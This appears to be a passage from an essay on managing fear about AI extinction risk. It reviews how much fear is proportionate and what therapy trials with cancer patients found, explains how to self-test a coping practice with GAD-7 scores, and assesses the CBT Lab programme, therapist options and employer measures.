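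A third reader warned that avoiding the clichés of madness doesn't make a person sane. Someone can stay calm by scorning anything that might change their mind. The reader thought Yudkowsky risked this when he dismissed journalists who asked how he was coping, some of whom might have been willing to listen.

### How much fear is the right amount?

Some people don't want to be calmer, because they think a danger this large deserves great fear. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez told Greenberg that these problems probably deserve more worry than people give them, and that part of her still thought constant fear was "proportionate to the truth". She also found it hard to let go of the idea that fear and guilt would make her work as hard as she wanted to.

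Yudkowsky defends painful feelings in an older essay, *Feeling Rational*, which Scammell and DivineMango quote. When something terrible happens, he considers his sadness rational and doesn't look for false silver linings. This seems right, because someone who concludes that their children will probably die young and never feels anything about it may not have taken it in.

Nobody can feel fear in proportion to the stakes. A 1% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and no one can be 80 million times as frightened as they would be for one person. Anyone who tried would be as frightened as they could be whether the risk was 1% or 90%, so they couldn't judge the risk by how afraid they felt.

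In his *Replacing Guilt* essays, Soares imagines that people have a "grim-o-meter", which sets how grim they feel, and advises them to detach it from the state of the world. Terrible things will be happening somewhere for as long as anyone lives, so a mood that depended on all of them would never lift. A person can still feel grim when their own circumstances call for it, such as at a funeral.

Fear can also be the wrong response to a real danger. Greenberg describes constant alertness as preparation for drastic action and says it can disrupt even digestion. The LessWrong writer Valentine goes further, claiming that people whose bodies are in emergency mode are misperceiving reality unless their survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes. A researcher with a p(doom) of 90% may be right about the next ten years and still be in no immediate danger.

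Greenberg suggested an exercise that he learned from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. Burns noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought their therapist wanted to reduce a painful feeling to zero, which seemed wrong to them. So he asked them to imagine a magic dial that controlled how much of the feeling they had, and to choose a setting. A person could do it like this:

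1. Name the feeling and rate it from 0 to 100.
2. Write down what it helps them do and what it costs them.
3. Choose the level they would set if they could.

Rodriguez realised at once that she would turn the imaginary dial for her fear much nearer to zero, though not all the way. A moment earlier she had been defending that fear. Greenberg cited no trial of the exercise, but it may help someone who feels that being less afraid would be disloyal, because they can see that they don't want the fear they have been defending.

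He also pointed out that strong feelings come and go. A few days after a loved one dies, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about the death, then be overwhelmed with sadness in the afternoon. Nobody would take this to mean that they hadn't loved the person. Similarly, someone who enjoys an evening without thinking about AI hasn't necessarily stopped taking it seriously.

### What trials with cancer patients found

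ConquerFear is a treatment for people who have had cancer and are very afraid that it will come back. Therapists teach them to control their attention, change their beliefs about worry, accept difficult thoughts, check for symptoms sensibly, and set goals based on what they value. In 2017, Phyllis Butow and colleagues published a trial with 222 survivors of breast cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma, all with high levels of this fear. They randomly assigned 121 to five sessions of ConquerFear and 101 to relaxation training. Fear of recurrence fell more in the ConquerFear group, and on the main measure the difference remained six months later. The relaxation group also spent time with a therapist, so a therapist's attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

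A 2019 meta-analysis by Nina Tauber and colleagues found that psychological treatment for this fear had an average benefit of 0.33 standard deviations in 23 controlled trials, falling slightly to 0.28 at follow-up. This is a small effect, with the average treated patient ending up less afraid than about 63% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.42 for newer therapies, which try to change how people relate to their thoughts and include acceptance-based ones, compared with 0.24 for traditional cognitive behavioural therapies.

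Butow's patients had cancers that doctors could cure, and many could expect to live for decades. Their fear was reasonable, but their odds were much better than those someone with a p(doom) of 90% believes they face. People with advanced cancer are a closer match. William Breitbart and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 253 of them to eight weeks of meaning-centred group therapy, which helps patients find meaning in the life they have left, or an ordinary support group. Patients in the meaning-centred groups improved more on quality of life, depression and hopelessness, even when the analysis included people who had never attended. But anxiety changed by about the same amount in both groups. Someone with a bleak view of AI might therefore hope that this kind of therapy would make life feel more worthwhile, but not expect it to make them less afraid.

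A person with cancer can usually expect other people to live on. Patients often find meaning in writing letters to their children or finishing a book, but extinction would leave no one to read them. In an essay about the atomic bomb that Scammell and DivineMango quote, C. S. Lewis reminded readers that they were all going to die anyway, and hoped the bomb would find them "doing sensible and human things". This may comfort someone who fears their own death, but not someone grieving for everybody who would have come later. On the other hand, people in AI safety have colleagues who face the same threat, whereas a patient can feel alone among healthy friends.

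The danger from AI is also in dispute. Doctors can base a prognosis on thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has a record of other species building superintelligence. Someone who accepts a p(doom) of 90% is therefore more likely to be far wrong than a patient who accepts a well-supported prognosis, and should be ready to revise the estimate even after making peace with it.

People who work on AI safety may also have some influence over the outcome, while most patients can take a treatment but aren't expected to help invent it. An alignment researcher may feel guilty about taking Sunday off, which makes it harder to separate what they can control from what they can't. Duleba thinks extinction risk is mostly outside a single person's control, though she tells people who can find a productive way to work on it to do so.

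## Testing whether the practice helps, and finding other help

Someone who starts using uncertainty reminders in a terrible week and feels better a month later can't tell whether the reminders helped. Keeping a few records makes it easier to tell, and may also show them that they need another kind of help.

Nobody seems to have published such records for this practice. The evidence in this section comes from research on an anxiety questionnaire, a charity's evaluation of its own programme, and surveys and comments from effective altruists.

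### Setting up the test

1. Before starting, choose one main outcome and two or three others.
2. Record them for four weeks without changing anything.
3. Use the practice for four weeks and keep recording.
4. Compare the averages.

The main outcome to track should be whatever the person most wants to change. Someone who lies awake could count the nights they slept less than six hours, and someone who can't stop reading forecasts could record the minutes from their phone's screen-time report. Finished tasks are a better measure of work than hours, because longer hours may only mean that the person has stopped resting.

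People testing the practice need to choose their main outcome in advance, because some outcomes will improve by chance. If four unrelated outcomes each have a 50% chance of improving by luck, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. Anyone who picks the best one afterwards will nearly always conclude that the practice worked, even if it didn't.

It's also worth writing down p(doom) at the start and end, to catch any fall that no news would justify.

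### Measuring anxiety with the GAD-7

The GAD-7 is a questionnaire about how often a person has been bothered over the past two weeks by seven problems, such as feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying and having trouble relaxing. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 21. According to Rula's *Interpreting GAD-7 scores*, 5 to 9 means mild symptoms, 10 to 14 moderate and 15 or more severe. A score of 10 or more suggests generalised anxiety disorder, though a clinician has to make the diagnosis.

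The last question is about how often a person was bothered by feeling afraid, as if something awful might happen. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% who has had a pleasant two weeks can therefore answer "not at all", even if they are inclined to answer "nearly every day" because they do think something awful might happen.

Clinicians often treat a change of about 4 points as the smallest that matters. *Sensitivity to change and minimal clinically important difference* (2020) derived that figure from 261 patients in a chronic depression trial and recommended checking it in people treated for anxiety. England's primary care therapy services also use 4.

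How far a score must fall before a person feels better probably depends on where they start. In *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) used two trials in which 1,122 depressed patients said at each follow-up whether they felt better. They estimated that a score had to fall by an average of 3.3 points for a patient to have a 50% chance of saying yes, and by more for people who began with more anxiety.

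| Starting GAD-7 score | Fall for a 50% chance of feeling better | Fall for a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 |

In *Establishment of a Reliable Change Index for the GAD-7*, Bischoff, Anderson and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of 6 points. This threshold tests whether a change is too large to be measurement error, not whether the patient notices it.

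### A fall of three points

Suppose someone fills in the GAD-7 every week and scores 12, 10, 13 and 11 in the month before they start the practice, then 9, 8, 10 and 7 in the month after. Their average improves by 3 points, from 11.5 to 8.5. That is less than 4, and less than the 5 that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues estimated for people who start at 11 or 12.

The improvement could still be real. An average of four scores is steadier than a single score, so measurement error is a less likely explanation than it would be for a 3-point difference between two single scores. But the practice may not have caused the improvement. The news may have been less frightening in the second month, or the person may have started at a low point and would have recovered without the practice.

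Another problem is that the weekly scores overlap, because the questions cover two weeks. The first score after someone starts the practice therefore includes the week before they started. Filling in the questionnaire every two weeks avoids this.

This person has a mildly encouraging result and might as well carry on, since the practice takes little effort. But their average was above 10 when they began, so they should consider seeing a doctor or therapist even if they think the practice is working.

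### Repeating the comparison

Continuing the practice for three months would show whether the improvement lasts, but it wouldn't rule out calm news as the explanation, because the news could stay calm that long. A better test is to stop and restart the practice several times.

Someone testing the practice could divide the next 20 weeks into five pairs of fortnights and toss a coin to decide which fortnight in each pair includes the practice. At the end of every fortnight, they would fill in the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire. If the practice makes no difference, the chance of a lower score in the practice fortnight of all five pairs is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. With only three pairs, it could be as high as 1 in 8, which is too easy to get by luck.

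Few people would want to give up enjoyable work for ten weeks for a test. They could keep working throughout and stop and restart only the reminder, and they would also learn whether they need both.

The result still wouldn't be certain. People can't make themselves forget the reminder during the fortnight without it, so some of its benefit may carry over and make the difference look smaller. They also know which fortnight they are in, and hoping that the reminder works may make the difference look larger. Nobody should stop medication or therapy for a test like this without asking whoever prescribed or provides it.

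### When self-help is not enough

This kind of testing is for people who are managing fairly well. Someone who has been unable to work, sleep or eat properly for a couple of weeks, or who has panic attacks, should see a doctor or therapist instead of spending two months collecting scores.

Anyone thinking about suicide needs help immediately, from emergency services or a crisis line. People can call the crisis line on 988 in the United States and Canada, or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. The GAD-7 has no question about suicide, so a low score is no reason to wait. People don't need to settle whether their fears about AI are correct before they call.

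### What the CBT Lab has measured

The best-measured programme for this community is the CBT Lab, an online course based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Rethink Wellbeing runs it for effective altruists, some of whom work on AI safety. Groups of about five people meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and again in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Including reading and exercises, the course takes four to five hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing offered the winter 2026–27 course free, with a deposit of up to $200 that participants get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. Applications closed on 5 October.

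*How Are EAs Really Doing?* (Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre, 2026) reports that the programme had more than 150 participants in three cohorts by February 2026. *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller count of 218. It is a preprint submitted in June that had not yet passed peer review, and some of its authors work for Rethink Wellbeing. The table shows how average scores changed between the start and week 12. The depression scale runs from 0 to 24.

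| Cohort | Fall in depression score | Fall in GAD-7 score | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 83% |
| 2024 | 2.59 | 1.17 | 81% |
| 2025 | 2.36 | 2.05 | 90% |

The falls in depression were statistically significant in all three years, but the fall in anxiety was significant only in 2025. None of the anxiety results comes close to 4 points. However, a fall of 2 might be noticeable to someone who began with a score of 6 or 7, and the average change can be small even if a few people improved a great deal.

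In its announcement, Rethink Wellbeing calls the research a "controlled clinical trial", but acknowledges that there was no untreated group and says the changes are not causal estimates. The trial compared three formats that participants chose themselves: the standard groups, a version with less guidance, and groups based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as made up of parts. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference between their results, although people in the less guided version attended only 51% of their sessions. That could mean all three formats helped about equally, or that none of them did much and people were recovering by themselves.

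A programme's benefit can look considerably smaller when measured against a comparison group. When Palmer et al. (2025) tested a digital programme for anxiety, participants improved by 1.1 standard deviations, but only 0.8 more than people on a waiting list. Participants in the CBT Lab improved by about 0.5 on a combined measure of mental health problems. If the same 0.3 were subtracted, only about 0.2 would remain. This is a rough illustration, as the two programmes and their participants differ. Rethink Wellbeing could measure the difference for its own programme by drawing lots whenever it has more applicants than places, and surveying the people who have to wait.

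Dropouts can also distort the results. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* reports on the 2024 course, which 59 people started. Eight dropped out and three more missed the week-12 survey. The report covers only the other 48, and Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that leaving out the rest may make the programme look more effective than it was.

Rethink Wellbeing also makes a striking claim about work. Its operations lead has written that the programme may add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. In 2024, the estimate of 8 came from adding two numbers:

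2.7 more hours worked + 5.2 hours' worth of higher productivity = 7.9 hours

Participants rated their own productivity, so about two-thirds of the gain depends on how efficient they felt. If the 11 people missing from the analysis gained nothing, the average gain for everyone who started would be 6.4 hours. The gain in 2023 was similar, at 8.6 hours, but most of it came from working longer, as average hours rose from 23 to 28 a week. Rethink Wellbeing reported about 8 hours again for 2025. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how much of this the programme caused. Extra hours also aren't necessarily good for someone who already can't stop working. Rethink Wellbeing says it doesn't emphasise productivity during the course because obsessing about impact often contributes to poor mental health.

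The CBT Lab combines a group, a workbook and several techniques, so even a good trial of it wouldn't show whether recalling uncertainty about AI timelines and risk helps. The Lab may still be a sensible next step for someone who tested that practice and was disappointed with the results.

### Finding a therapist

The EA Mental Health Navigator, a directory for effective altruists, lists about 80 therapists and coaches, and Astral Codex Ten also has a directory. One coach believes that plenty of help is available but few people use it. In nearly five years, this coach has had about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences and has taken on fewer than half of them, but admits to doing little self-promotion.

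People may be getting help elsewhere. In a 2021 survey aimed at effective altruists who were struggling with their mental health, 244 of the 319 who answered a question about treatment had tried psychotherapy. But about two-thirds of those who had looked for information about services said it was at least moderately hard to find, and 65 of 346 hadn't sought care in the past year even though they thought it could have helped. One person who is anxious about AI didn't find the existing directories very useful when looking for a therapist. Some therapists may therefore have openings that people who need them don't know how to find.

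Many therapists will know little about AI risk. In *Knowing too much alone*, a coach points out that explaining it may take up most of a session. A client could send half a page beforehand, such as:

> I think there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Informed people disagree about this, and you don't have to agree with me. I'd like help with sleeping and with not reading forecasts at midnight.

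They could also ask a few questions before committing to a course of therapy:

- Have you worked with people whose fears were realistic, such as cancer patients?
- Can you help me without first deciding whether I'm right about AI?
- How will we know after eight sessions whether this is working?
- What would you have to tell someone else? (This matters to people who have signed confidentiality agreements, who should also check what those agreements allow.)

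A therapist who treats the fear as irrational can make it worse, as Bella's did in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*. But a therapist can reasonably ask how someone arrived at a 90% estimate, especially if it goes up whenever they feel low.

Some people in the 2021 survey wanted a therapist who shared their values, because other therapists had treated their wish to do as much good as possible as a symptom. Another respondent thought an outside view would help. When a person's friends, colleagues and support group are all the same people, an outsider may be the only one able to notice that the group is part of the problem. Informal peer groups are cheap and can relieve loneliness, but they work best when members also have someone to talk to outside the field.

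### What employers can change

Therapy can't change some sources of worry, such as a job contract that ends in March. Engage for Success' *Wellbeing is shaped more by job design than individual resilience* describes a 2026 survey, with 4,375 responses from 77 organisations, that linked wellbeing to workload, leadership and how teams work together. Only 27% of respondents reported favourable conditions for a sustainable workload. The survey covered general workplaces and can't show that changing people's workload would make them feel better, but workload is a plausible place to start.

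An AI safety organisation could tell staff several months ahead whether it will renew their contracts. It could put one person on call for urgent news each weekend so that everyone else can ignore it. Managers could stop praising people for working extreme hours, and could agree with new staff, before they start, on when they will be unavailable. If the organisation pays for therapy, staff should be able to use it without their manager finding out. Small organisations that can't afford to pay for therapy could include the cost in their grant applications.

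None of these measures seems to have been tested in AI safety. An employer with several teams could introduce a measure first in a randomly chosen half of them, then compare the two groups' anonymous survey answers after three months.
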